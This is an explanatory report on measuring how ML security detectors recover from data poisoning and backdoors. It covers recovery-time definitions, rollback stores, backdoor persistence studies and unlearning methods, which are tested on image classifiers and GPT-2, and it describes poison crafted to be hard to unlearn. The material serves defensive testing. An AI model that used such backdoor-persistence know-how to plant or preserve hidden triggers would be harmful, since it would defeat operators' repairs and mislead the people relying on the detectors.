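|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% of verdicts on attacks changed to "benign" | 26 | 7 | 8 of 10 |
| 20% of verdicts on attacks changed to "benign" | 58 | 6 | 10 of 10 |
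| 5% of verdicts on legitimate activity changed to "malicious" | 9 | 30 | 9 of 10 |
| 20% of verdicts on legitimate activity changed to "malicious" | 7 | 84 | 10 of 10 |
| One extra attack, correctly marked "malicious" | 9 | 52 | 6 of 10 |
| Unusual legitimate requests, no injected verdicts | 10 | 19 | 3 of 10 |

If we count only missed attacks, the agent does at least as well in the last four conditions as in the clean control. The average for the extra attack is also misleading because the runs fall into two groups. In four runs the agent wrote a narrow rule and blocked about eight requests, as usual, while in the other six it blocked about 80. The owner can compare the two groups' rules to see what made some too broad.

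## How is time to recovery measured?

Time to recovery is the time from a stated starting event until the detector is back within its limits and stays there. An owner needs to know how long the damage from poisoned data lasts, as well as how bad it is. A detector that misses an extra 9% of attacks for one day does less harm than one that misses an extra 1% for a month.

A recovery time means little unless the starting event is also given. In 2013, Microsoft corrected false alarms in its antivirus software within eight hours, but the crafted files that caused them had entered its system a day earlier. Recovery took more than a day if measured from the arrival of those files.

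### One incident, several recovery times

Suppose a company trains a new malware detector at the end of every week on the last 12 weeks of data and deploys it straight away. Poisoned files enter the data in weeks 1 and 2. The team discovers them just after training the week-5 model. Within hours it puts an old, clean model back into service. It then spends a week removing the poisoned files and deploys a new clean model at the end of week 6. (The company and its figures are invented.)

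| Event | Day | Days from this event to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First poisoned record arrives | 0 | 42 |
| First poisoned model goes live | 7 | 35 |
| Detection | 35 | 7 |
| Containment (the old model replaces the poisoned one) | 35 | 7 |
| Clean model goes live and performance returns to its limits | 42 | 0 |
| Performance has stayed within its limits for three weeks | 63 | – |

The company could truthfully report a recovery time of 42, 35 or 7 days, depending on when it starts counting. The 42 days start when the poison entered the data, a week before it reached a live detector. Customers care more about the 35 days, which start when the poison reached that detector. The 7 days measure how fast the team worked once it knew about the poison, and could have been the same if the poison had gone unnoticed for a year.

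The company dates detection from the moment someone decides that the detector can't be trusted, because an alarm that nobody reads shouldn't count. It dates recovery from the start of the first three-week period within the limits, so that a single good week doesn't count as recovery. The team can't confirm recovery until that period ends.

The main intervals are differences between these dates:

detection delay = detection − first poisoned model live

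repair time = clean model live − detection

total exposure = performance back within limits − first poisoned model live

Here the detection delay is 28 days and the repair time is 7 days, for a total exposure of 35 days. Halving the detection delay would shorten the exposure by 14 days, compared with 3.5 days for halving the repair time.

These intervals don't show how many attacks got through. For that, the tester adds up the losses week by week:

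extra missed attacks = sum over all weeks of (attacks that week × recall lost that week)

The recall lost is the clean control's recall minus that of the detector in use. If 10,000 malicious files arrive each week, and recall is 95% for the control and 86% for the poisoned detector, customers are exposed to 900 more malicious files a week. The tester can calculate the extra false alarms the same way, by multiplying the number of benign files by the rise in the false positive rate. The tester knows the number of attacks in a drill, but after a real incident the company has to estimate it, for example by rescanning stored files with the repaired detector.

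Repairing a detector doesn't undo its past mistakes. In November 2026, a faulty update to Microsoft's anti-spam rules made its servers reject legitimate mail to Outlook.com and related addresses. Poisoning didn't cause this failure, but recovery time can be measured in the same way. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *已修复：微软承认Outlook误拦正常邮件，被拒邮件需重新发送* (2026), says the rejections had begun by 5 November and normal mail resumed on 9 November, after Microsoft withdrew the update. The filter therefore took at least about four days to recover. Microsoft couldn't restore the rejected messages because they had never reached a mailbox, so the senders had to send them again.

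### How long poison stays in the data

Two measures describe when poison arrived. *Earliness* is the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection, and *duration* is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last. Data collection for the week-5 model ended on day 35. If the first poisoned file arrived on day 0 and the last on day 14, the earliness is 35 days and the duration is 14 days.

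Earliness grows by a week with every new model until the first poisoned files drop out of the data. It shows how far back the team must look for a clean model, and some mathematical guarantees also depend on it. Duration shows how long a stretch of data the team has to search. It also distinguishes poisoned files that arrive all at once from those that arrive gradually, even when the poisoning rate is the same.

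If nobody in the example acts, the poison eventually ages out. The week-12 model learns from weeks 1 to 12. The week-13 model learns from weeks 2 to 13, so it still includes the second week of poison. The company trains its first clean model at the end of week 14, on weeks 3 to 14. In general:

week of the first clean model = last poisoned week + length of the training window in weeks

By then the company has trained 13 poisoned models in a row, which were in service from week 2 to week 14. A longer window gives the detector more examples to learn from, but it also keeps the poisoned data for longer.

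However, if the poisoned detector's verdicts become training labels, the data from weeks 3 to 14 may contain its mistakes, and even the week-14 model won't be clean.

Some detectors also keep old examples on purpose. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) built an intrusion detector that trains again on stored traffic at every update so it doesn't forget older attacks. Poisoned examples in such a store can affect every update for as long as they stay there, so waiting may not help the detector recover.

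### How many old models to keep

Restoring an old model is usually the fastest form of containment, but only if the company still has a clean one. Suppose the week-1 model was the first to be poisoned, and the team discovers the poison just after training the week-5 model. The last five models are all poisoned, so the company has a clean one to restore only if it kept at least the last six.

The store must therefore hold one more model than the number of poisoned models trained before detection. With a 12-week window and two weeks of poison, a store of 14 would always contain a clean model, because the 14th model trained after the poisoning starts is clean even if no one has detected the poison. The team would still have to work out which of the 14 to trust.

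*MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), tells owners to keep versions of both data and models so that they can return to a "known good" one. It doesn't specify how many versions to keep or how quickly owners should be able to restore one. An owner can keep enough versions to go back somewhat further than the longest detection delay in its own drills.

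Research on rollback often assumes that detection is quick. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes a defence that saves the model before each new training task, tests it afterwards and restores the saved model if the test finds poison. One saved model is enough as long as the test catches the poison before the next task begins. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a detected attack has no effect on later models, because the algorithm rolls the model back and discards the poisoned update. The company in the example can't rely on quick detection, since it trained four more models on the poisoned data before anyone noticed.

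Late detection can make recovery impossible in other systems too. *RISK* (2026) tested recovery procedures in industrial control systems, where a physical process may leave only seconds to react. In each of three systems, safe recovery was already impossible in 73% to 78% of the scenarios by the time of detection. These were test scenarios, so the percentages don't show how often real attacks would end this way. But they are a good reason to record both how long detection took and whether recovery was still possible at that point.

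### The cost of going back

The model from before week 1 was not trained on five weeks of new threats. Malware detectors can become less effective quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a classifier on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months without updates. At a steady rate, it would lose about 0.04 in five weeks, though one new malware family could make the loss much larger in a particular five weeks.

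Suppose the old model in the example falls 0.6 percentage points further behind the clean control in recall for every week it is out of date. In week 6 it is five weeks out of date, so its recall is 92%. That is better than the poisoned detector's 86% but below the 93% minimum the owner set in an earlier example, so restoring the old model contains the damage but does not complete the recovery.

The company could have responded in several ways. The table assumes that every poisoned model loses nine points of recall and that a repaired model performs as well as the control:

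| Response | Days from first poisoned model to recovery | Extra missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 91 | 11,700 |
| Restore the old model and wait for the poison to age out | 91 | 8,460 |
| Keep the poisoned model for a week while preparing a clean one | 35 | 4,500 |
| Restore the old model for that week, then deploy the clean one | 35 | 3,900 |

Responses with the same recovery time can miss very different numbers of attacks, so a tester should report both recovery time and missed attacks. The second response removes the poisoned model a week sooner than the third, yet it misses nearly twice as many attacks because the old model stays in service for nine weeks and keeps getting worse. Once the old model was more than 15 weeks out of date, it would miss more attacks than the poisoned one.

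Restoring a model doesn't clean the training data. If the company restores the old model but leaves its weekly training running, the next model will learn from the data from weeks 1 and 2 again. A recovery drill should therefore continue through at least one more scheduled training run. A separate test is needed to check whether a model trained after a clean-up is as good as the control.

### Why drills make recovery look fast

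Analysts who know a drill is under way will check charts they normally ignore, which shortens the detection delay. To prevent this, the tester can agree with management on a period of several months, pick a random injection date within it, and tell only the people who must be able to stop the test.

An offline drill also has no customers to report errors, so it tests only the company's own monitoring. Microsoft withdrew its anti-spam update after users complained about bounced mail, but users can't report a missed attack they haven't noticed. Detection delay should therefore be measured separately for false alarms and missed attacks.

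Repair is too easy when the team knows the injection date. In a realistic drill, the team has to work out the date, and the tester records how far off it was. If the team in the example wrongly concludes that the poisoning began in week 2, it will restore the week-1 model, which is poisoned. Real incidents can also contain false leads. In the Outlook case, some of the bounce messages cited missing authentication records even when the sender's records were valid. A team that followed such a lead would lose time, and a scripted drill doesn't include that delay.

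The repair team shouldn't see the tester's ledger of injected records until it has finished, because a program could use the ledger to find and delete every poisoned file almost instantly. Afterward, the tester can use the ledger to count the poisoned files the team missed and the clean files it threw away.

If the reference set is contaminated, a poisoned detector can score better on it than a clean one, so the measured recovery time can be too short or too long. Files collected and labelled before week 1 are free of this poison but out of date, so the tester also needs recent, independently labelled files.

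Ariffin and colleagues ran into a related problem when they measured how often their backdoors worked. They estimated the attack success rate by dividing the extra misses in each round by the number of test samples to which they had just added the trigger. Their program reused the test data, so triggers from an earlier round remained when the same type of attack became the target again. Partly for this reason, two of their nine results were 199% and 220%. A third, 150%, came from a round with only 20 triggered samples, where ordinary differences between two trained models were enough to distort the result. These errors were obvious because a success rate can't exceed 100%. If leftover triggers had instead raised a rate from 20% to 60%, the backdoor would have seemed slow to fade.

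### Average recall and backdoors recover separately

A backdoor can leave average performance almost unchanged, so a recovery timer that starts when recall or accuracy drops may never start. In the tests by Ariffin and colleagues, accuracy stayed above 97%, while the backdoor worked at least 95% of the time in the six results without the measurement problem. An owner who watched only accuracy could record a recovery time of zero while the detector still let the attacker through.

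The tester therefore needs to measure a second recovery time, which ends when the attack success rate has returned to about the clean control's level and stays there. The tester can measure this only in a drill or after somebody has identified the trigger, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, defined a measure of recovery time called γ-survivability, the largest number of model updates after the poisoning stops during which the attack success rate stays above a threshold γ. They planted backdoors in image classifiers, then repeatedly updated each classifier with clean images that changed a little each time. The backdoors gradually faded while ordinary accuracy stayed level, so the recovery was not visible in the accuracy figures.

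Backdoors lasted longer as the poisoning rate rose at first, but at higher rates their survival time fell and eventually reached zero. A tester who tries only the highest rate therefore can't assume that backdoors planted at lower rates disappear sooner. Survival time also depended on the training settings and on how much the new data differed from the old, so the number of updates a backdoor survives in one pipeline may not apply to another.

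Li and colleagues set γ at 50%, which is convenient for comparing attacks, but a backdoor that works 49% of the time is still very useful to an attacker. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) uses a similar measure, the number of honest training steps a model can go through before the backdoor's success rate drops below a chosen threshold. It treats the backdoor as eradicated after one more step.

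Evidence from another shared-training system suggests more caution. In *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), 16 computers jointly trained an image classifier, and one of them planted a backdoor. In the 80 rounds after the attacker stopped at round 100, the backdoor's average success rate on the honest computers fell by only 30 percentage points, and it rebounded rapidly when the attacker started again. The rebound alone doesn't prove that the model had kept traces of the backdoor, because fresh poison would also work on a clean model. A tester could check by giving a clean control model the same fresh poison and comparing how fast the two success rates rise.

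Damage from wrong labels can disappear much sooner. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) studied image classifiers that many participants train together without pooling their data. Malicious participants mislabelled one class of images during the first 75 rounds of training. Recall for that class fell, then recovered quickly after they left. The systems and attacks differ too much to compare recovery speeds directly, but recovery from label flipping is not a reliable basis for predicting recovery from a backdoor.

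### What researchers have measured

Nobody has published a measurement of full recovery time in a working security operation, from the first poisoned record through detection and repair to stable performance. Most studies of recovery measure only how long the repair takes. In *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), the procedure starts with a list of the malicious participants, then picks a stored model and retrains from it. *PDLRecover* (2025) describes earlier work of this kind as trying to make recovery faster and reduce its storage needs. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) compares methods for repairing text-summarising models partly by running time. Such figures can help an owner estimate the computing part of the repair time, but they leave out the weeks before anyone knew about the poison.

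In *RPAL*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2023) made the closest measurement for malware. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. They flipped between 2% and 16% of the training labels, then tracked the classifiers through 24 months of newer apps. The classifiers used active learning, which selects the new apps a classifier is least certain about, obtains labels for them and retrains the classifier. Nobody looked for the poisoned labels or removed them, so any recovery was a by-product of learning from new data.

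Each poisoned classifier had a twin that was never poisoned. McFadden and colleagues called the first month in which the poisoned classifier came within 0.02 of its twin's score the *intercept*. For classifiers that used Drebin, one of two methods of turning an app into features, the intercepts in months were:

| Share of new apps labelled | 2% poisoned | 4% poisoned | 8% poisoned | 16% poisoned |
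|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 16 | 21 | >24 |
| 4% | 8 | 12 | 19 | >24 |
| 8% | 7 | 8 | 14 | >24 |
| 16% | 4 | 10 | 14 | 19 |

More labelling usually helped, but heavy poisoning could outweigh it. With 4% poison and 2% labelling, the classifier first reached its twin's level in month 16, but it was within the margin in only 44% of the months from then on. Measuring recovery time therefore requires a waiting period, because a rule that stopped at the first good month would have declared recovery far too soon.

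A follow-up paper, *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning for Android Malware* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2024), tested three types of classifier on apps from 2015 to 2018. With a margin of 0.05, the average intercept was nine months, and classifiers stayed within the margin for 70% of the months after it. With a margin of 0.01, that share fell to 53%. Anyone reporting a recovery time therefore has to give the margin used. The twin's performance also declines over time, so a classifier can match it when both perform badly. For this reason, an owner should also check the detector against fixed limits.

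These recovery times are long, but they come from an offline simulation in which nobody tried to repair the detector. A company that found the poison and had a clean model ready could recover much faster, while one that trained on a feed with fresh poison every month might not recover at all.

#### Runs that end before recovery

Three of the four Drebin classifiers with 16% poison had not reached their twins' level when the data ran out. McFadden and colleagues rightly report these as ">24" months. If they had dropped the unfinished runs, the average for 16% poison would have been 19 months, from a single classifier, which looks only slightly worse than the 17 months for 8% poison. Recording the unfinished runs as 24 months would also understate the average. The survival scores of Li and colleagues have this problem because they counted at most 14 updates, so a backdoor that outlasted them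 all could score no more than 14.

A recovery drill can end before the detector recovers, just as a medical trial can end while some patients are still alive. Testers can handle these unfinished runs with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for such trials. Each time a run recovers, the tester multiplies the estimated share of unrecovered runs by the fraction of runs still under observation that did not recover at that point. Runs that end before recovery are included in that fraction until they end.

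Suppose a company carries out ten drills of up to 14 days each. Four recover, on days 3, 5, 6 and 9. The company breaks off one on day 7 because it needs the staff elsewhere, and the other five have not recovered by day 14. The estimate is

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 5/6 = 0.58

so about 58% of such incidents would last longer than 14 days. The last fraction is 5/6 because only six runs were still under observation on day 9. The average of the four finished drills is 5.75 days, which would give the owner a badly mistaken idea of a typical recovery. Since the share never falls to half, the median recovery time is simply "more than 14 days".

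This error can be large in real security data. In their study of the SigmaHQ collection of detection rules, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite an earlier analysis of rule changes that maintainers later reversed, which found a median restoration time of 114.5 hours, just under five days. That figure leaves out changes that were never reversed. When Dhananjeyan and Kumaran instead followed every exclusion from the day maintainers added it, they estimated with the Kaplan–Meier method that 96.6% lasted at least a month. The two analyses cover somewhat different sets of changes, but a team that knew only the first figure might expect a bad exclusion to disappear within a week.

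## Does removing the poisoned data repair the detector?

Removing the poisoned data repairs the detector if the team finds all of it and trains a new detector on the rest. If the team misses some, the new detector can be as badly damaged as the old one. A team that has restored an old model to gain time therefore still has to decide what to do with an incomplete list of poisoned files. It can retrain without the listed files, look for more by tracing bad predictions back to the training data, or edit the trained model directly, which researchers call machine unlearning.

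Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, so the percentages may not hold for malware or network traffic detectors. The reasons repairs fail probably apply there too.

### Retraining when some poison is left

To retrain, the team deletes the files it has identified as poisoned and runs the normal training program from the start on the rest. A full training run can be prohibitively expensive for a very large model, but the expense matters less to a company that already retrains its malware classifier every week.

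Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested repair with an incomplete list of the poisoned images. They planted a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small white patch to 500 training images, 1% of the training set, and giving them all the same label. They then tried to repair the classifier with between 10% and 100% of those images identified, chosen at random. Retraining without the identified images worked when the list was complete, but brought no improvement when less than 80% of the poison was identified.

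The dose-response curve explains why. A team that finds 70% of 500 poisoned images leaves 150 in the data, which may be plenty to teach the model the trigger again. If a detector tolerates at most *T* poisoned files and the attacker inserted *N*, the team has to find at least this share of them:

share to find = 1 − *T*/*N*

In Lelle's experiment, the backdoor hardly worked with 10 poisoned examples and always worked with 25. If an attacker had inserted 100, the team would have had to find and remove about 90% of them to get down to 10. With 1,000, it would have had to remove about 99%. A tester who has measured how the backdoor's success rate changes with the number of poisoned examples can therefore estimate how thorough a search has to be, provided the examples the team misses are no more harmful than the ones it finds.

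Goel and colleagues also tested wrong labels by swapping the labels on half the images in each of two classes, such as cats and dogs. This time, retraining helped steadily more as the list of known mislabelled images grew, presumably because each wrong label does a little damage of its own. A repair drill that uses only flipped labels will therefore make a partial clean-up look more effective than it would be against a backdoor.

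### Tracing a bad prediction back to the data

One way to get a more complete list of the poisoned data is to work back from a prediction that the poison has corrupted. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs only one such prediction and no knowledge of how the attack works.

Their method relies on influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample contributed to a particular prediction without retraining the model. By themselves, these estimates often pick out the wrong samples. Δ-Influence therefore computes them again after altering the misclassified image, for example by blurring or rotating it, and pairing it with a random label. For training sample *i* and alteration *j*, it calculates

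Δ(*i*, *j*) = influence of *i* on the altered image − influence of *i* on the original image

The alteration breaks the link between the poison and the prediction, so Δ is consistently negative for poisoned samples but shows no clear pattern for clean ones. The method flags a sample if Δ falls below a set threshold for nearly all the alterations, and the team then retrains without the flagged samples.

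Li, Li and colleagues tried this on three kinds of attack and two image datasets. In all six combinations, the attack's success rate fell below 5% after retraining, while the best competing methods achieved this in three. But most of the flagged images were clean. For the white-patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, the method found 99.1% of the 500 poisoned images, but only 17.6% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Removing all the flagged images would have discarded about 2,300 clean ones, nearly 5% of the training set.

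The classifier lost little accuracy because the data contained thousands of similar photographs. A malware detector, however, might lose its only samples of a new malware family. Starting from more bad predictions reduces the share of clean data among what is flagged. On a third set of images, starting from five bad predictions instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were poisoned from 49% to 67%.

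The share of poisoned data found can also be a poor guide to whether the repair will work. One of the attacks, Witches' Brew, makes faint changes to correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies one chosen target. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack completely. When Li, Li and colleagues removed only the other 80.6% of the poisoned images, the attack still worked every time, so the 19.4% were enough to sustain it.

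Tracing requires the stored training data, access to the model's internals and at least one wrong prediction caused by the poison. A security team may struggle to find such a prediction, because customers rarely report missed attacks. A known poisoned training file is a less reliable starting point, and the repair failed when it started from one in the Witches' Brew test on CIFAR-10. The team would also need a substitute for blurring and rotating images, such as changes to a program file that might disturb a trigger without altering the program's behaviour.

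### Editing a model with a partial list

Researchers developed machine unlearning mainly for privacy, so that a company could delete a person's data without retraining its models. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) also describes it as a way to repair models after poisoning and backdoor attacks. Many unlearning methods train the model a little further on the remaining data. If that data still contains poison, the extra training can reinforce the backdoor.

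Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, avoided this by changing the model's weights without any further training. They built on an earlier method called selective synaptic dampening, which estimates how important each weight is to the identified poison and to the training data as a whole. It shrinks a weight if

importance to the identified poison > α × importance to all the training data

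Undiscovered poison has little effect on the right-hand side because it makes up so little of the training data. A lower α changes more weights. Potion starts by changing few weights, then changes more until the model gives the identified poison the attacker's label only a fifth as often as before. Some of the poisoned images really belonged to the class the attacker chose, so the target isn't zero. Potion's method of estimating importance also produces fewer extreme values, so it is less likely to damage weights that ordinary images need.

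The tests used 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, with 10% to 100% of them identified. "Healed" below means that the model correctly classifies an image containing the trigger, relative to a model retrained without any of the poisoned images.

| Repair | Healed, average for 10% to 100% identified | Healed, all identified | Healed, one image identified | Average change in ordinary accuracy, 10% to 100% identified |
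|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0 |
| Full retraining | 40.7% | 99.99% | 19.5% | 0.0 points |
| Earlier dampening method | 83.4% | 85.9% | 18.2% | −5.7 points |
| Potion | 93.7% | 94.5% | 68.0% | −1.4 points |

Retraining did best when the list of poisoned data was complete. It averaged 40.7% across all ten levels of identification, but about 34% across the nine with incomplete lists, only 16 points better than no repair. Potion healed nearly as much with a partial list as with a full one.

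Potion's lead depends on the attack. On a much larger collection of photographs, where the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, Potion healed 68.0% and retraining 65.1%. When only one poisoned image was known, neither method could remove a patch that moved from corner to corner. Schoepf and colleagues didn't test flipped labels, arguing that mislabelled images share no feature for the method to remove. Goel and colleagues' results support this argument. They swapped the labels of two classes, and the earlier dampening method brought no improvement.

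Potion was also fast, taking 11 seconds on the smaller of the two models, compared with 141 seconds for retraining. But it repairs only the model, not the training data, so the next scheduled training could bring the backdoor back, as it could after restoring an old model. For a detector that is retrained regularly, Potion is at best a stopgap while the team looks for the rest of the poison.

The loss of 1.4 points of accuracy could matter more than it seems. If the whole loss fell on benign files, a detector's false positive rate would rise from 1% to 2.4%. The accuracy of the list also matters. When Li, Li and colleagues passed the images flagged by Δ-Influence to several repair methods, the earlier dampening method removed the poison but lost a lot of accuracy, because so many of the flagged images were clean. Retraining and continued training worked much better. Weight editing is therefore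 better suited to a short, reliable list, and retraining to a long one with many false alarms.

In a test on medical scans with only two possible labels, Goel and colleagues found that an unlearning method called SCRUB needed much less of the poison to be identified than retraining did to work well. SCRUB pushes the model away from the labels on the identified poison, and when there are only two labels, the other one is correct. Many malware detectors also choose between two labels, so SCRUB may work well for them too and is worth including in a test.

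### Unlearning with a complete list

Unlearning can fail to repair a model fully even when the team has found all the poisoned data. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) flipped labels between pairs of image classes, such as cats and trucks, and then tried to correct them in the trained model. The repairs reduced the damage, but none removed it completely.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each method received every poisoned sample and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training, but none removed every kind of poison.

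Ordinary accuracy did not reliably show whether a repair had worked. At its highest dose, an attack meant to lower accuracy in general had reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training on the clean data raised this to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. The same repair typically failed against attacks on particular targets, even though the model's ordinary accuracy looked fine. Some repairs made the model worse. Resetting and retraining only the last layers of the damaged classifier left it at 43.3% accuracy.

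Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why a repair may be incomplete. Poison moves a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary samples would, so a short repair may not move them all the way back. The poison may also move the weights in directions that training on clean data hardly affects. Experiments on simpler models supported both ideas, but those experiments are weaker evidence about deep networks.

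They also devised a check for traces that don't show up in accuracy. Before training, the tester adds random noise to some samples and keeps a record of it. The noise is too faint to affect the model's performance, but training leaves a slight imprint of it in the weights. After the repair, the tester calculates for each of these samples

*I* = (*g* · *ξ*) ÷ (*ε* × length of *g*)

where *ξ* is the recorded noise, *ε* is its standard deviation, and *g* shows how the model's error on the original sample changes with each part of the input. If no trace is left, the values of *I* average about zero, as they would for fresh noise. An average clearly above zero means that the model still depends on the deleted samples. On the image classifier, this check found traces after every unlearning method, although most of the methods had done well on a standard privacy test. A security tester could try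 the same thing with a detector's numerical features.

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 methods, including retraining, and tested most of them on poisoned images. Again, the methods were given all the poisoned images. Most removed a backdoor and kept the classifier accurate, a much better result than Pawelczyk and colleagues got. The attacks may explain the difference. *MUBox* used a visible patch on 10% of the training images, whereas the image attack that was so hard to remove in the other study made subtle changes to 1.5%.

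Methods that worked against one attack didn't always work against another. FCS was among the best methods for repairing flipped labels, but it left the backdoor working 35% of the time. Several other methods restored accuracy after label flipping, but the model still reproduced many of the wrong labels. L-CODEC had the worst result, leaving a model that put every image in the attacker's chosen class.

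The time and storage required varied just as widely. In a separate test that removed 1,000 ordinary images, most methods took less than a tenth as long as retraining, but L-CODEC took eight times as long. Another method, Amnesiac, needed 428 gigabytes of records from the original training, so an owner would have to start keeping them before any attack. SISA splits the data among several models so that only the affected ones need retraining. With five models it saved less than 4% of the time, probably because the 1,000 images were spread across all of them. Even before the repair, its accuracy was about nine points lower than the ordinary model's.

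Most of these methods date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Pawelczyk and colleagues still conclude in the January 2026 revision of their paper that unlearning offers limited benefit over retraining. An owner considering a current method should test it on their own detector with several kinds of poison.

### Poison that makes the repair slow

An attacker can also design poison to be expensive to remove. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, showed this for an unlearning method that works on simple linear models. The method deletes a sample with a quick approximate update and keeps a running limit on the accumulated error. When the limit gets too high, it retrains the model from scratch. The poisoned samples used up this allowance much faster than ordinary ones:

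| Data | Quick deletions before a full retraining, ordinary samples | Quick deletions before a full retraining, poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Handwritten digits, 3 and 8 only | 132 | 8.2 |
| Clothing | 119 | 38.9 |
| Movement sensors | 42.2 | 9.0 |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, so nothing would have looked wrong before the repair began. The poison worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the real training set.

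Marchant and colleagues cite earlier work in which full retraining took about 1,000 times as long as a quick update. At that ratio, deleting a poisoned sample in the two-digit test would take, on average, about 13 times as long as deleting an ordinary one. A drill that measured repair time only on randomly chosen faults would miss this slowdown.

However, the researchers deleted the samples one at a time, as a company would when individual users ask it to erase their data. A security team that deletes all the known poison together needs at most one full retraining. The attack would matter more if the team kept finding a few poisoned files each day. In either case, the team should allow time for full retraining if its repair method can fall back on it.

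### Testing a repair with part of the poison hidden

Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend poisoning a model, measuring the effect, running the repair and measuring again. A tester can make this test more realistic by giving the repair team only part of the list of injected records.

Suppose the malware company injects 500 malicious files that carry a harmless marker and the label "benign". It repeats the repair with all 500 files identified, then with 250 and with 50. As with the doses in the earlier test, each shorter list is part of the longer one. With five seeds for each condition, the average results might look like this (the figures are invented):

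| Repair | Poison identified | Recall | False positive rate | Marked malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | – | 95.0% | 1.0% | 5% |
| None | – | 94.9% | 1.0% | 97% |
| Retraining | 100% | 95.0% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Retraining | 50% | 94.9% | 1.0% | 95% |
| Retraining | 10% | 94.9% | 1.0% | 97% |
| Weight editing | 100% | 94.1% | 1.5% | 9% |
| Weight editing | 50% | 94.0% | 1.6% | 10% |
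| Weight editing | 10% | 93.6% | 2.3% | 16% |

Every detector in the table meets the owner's minimum recall of 93%, including the one that nobody repaired. Only the last column shows that retraining with half the list achieved almost nothing. Weight editing removed most of the backdoor even with 10% of the poison identified, but in that case the detector exceeded the 2% limit on false positives. With half the list, the owner could use the edited detector for a few days while the team searched for the other 250 files. The test should continue through the next scheduled training.

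Choosing the hidden files at random probably makes the repair too easy. A real team tends to find poisoned files that look alike, such as those from one account, and miss the rest. A second series could therefore hide everything from one source or one week. The tester could also mix clean files into the list, perhaps five for every poisoned one, roughly the ratio Δ-Influence produced for the white patch on CIFAR-10.

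The repair team may use its list of poisoned files to search for more, as it would in a real incident. The tester should record how many hidden files the team finds before the repair starts, because otherwise a good search could make a weak repair method look effective. Flipped labels need a separate series of tests.

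## What does a passed test say about an attacker who adapts?

A passed failure-injection test shows that a detector usually tolerates the kinds of fault the tester chose. An adaptive attacker, who knows or learns the defence and designs the poison to get past it, looks for the exceptions. The tester estimates an average, while the attacker wants a maximum:

average damage = sum over all faults of (chance that the injector picks the fault × damage the fault does)

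worst-case damage = the most damage that any fault within the attacker's reach would do

Suppose an injector picks at random from 10,000 equally likely faults. All but one cost the detector one percentage point of recall, and the last costs 60 points. The average loss is 1.006 points, so the disastrous fault hardly affects it. A tester who makes 1,000 random injections will miss that fault with probability

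0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.905

or about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of hitting it at least once takes about 30,000 injections, and each one means training a detector. Narrower confidence intervals don't help, because they only pin down the average more precisely.

An attacker can choose which files to mislabel instead of picking them at random. At the highest dose in the malware company's test, the injector flipped the labels of 3,000 of the partner's 50,000 malicious files. Suppose 50 of those files belong to one family. A random draw mislabels three of them on average, and the chance that it mislabels all 50 is roughly 1 in 10⁶¹. An attacker who wants to protect that family can flip only those 50 labels, 2,950 fewer than the injector flipped.

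Some faults will never appear in a test, however many runs the tester makes. For example, an injector that only flips labels will never produce a specially crafted file. But a real attacker may do less than the worst-case damage, because they also have to find the fault and get it into the feed.

### Label errors that follow a pattern

Label errors can do more harm when they follow a pattern, even an unintended one. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) compared random and biased label errors on 15 datasets about subjects such as health, income and education, using 22 kinds of classifier. For the random errors, they flipped up to half of all labels, regardless of content. For the biased errors, they flipped 30% of the labels in one group, such as people living in poverty, which was about 7% of all labels. Most of these flips were in one direction.

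The best classifiers lost little accuracy when the label errors were random. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, was 85.1% accurate on clean data and 83.6% accurate with 30% to 40% of the labels flipped. Its area under the ROC curve fell further, from 0.840 to 0.788.

Biased errors did far more harm per wrong label than random errors. ResNet, a neural network, lost 4.4% of its area under the curve on average when about 7% of the labels had biased errors, but only about 1% when 10% to 20% of the labels had random errors.

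The harm was also uneven across groups, with the gap in recall between them widening by about 22 percentage points on average. In an unemployment dataset, accuracy stayed near 97% while the differences between groups grew sharply. In a security test, the groups would be malware families, file types or customers.

The ranking of the classifiers also changed with the type of error. Models built from decision trees were the most stable under random errors. Under biased errors, the loss in area under the curve was a third smaller for a well-tuned transformer (another type of neural network) than for XGBoost, the most robust of the tree-based models. An owner who chose a detector by its results under random errors could therefore choose one that is less robust to biased errors.

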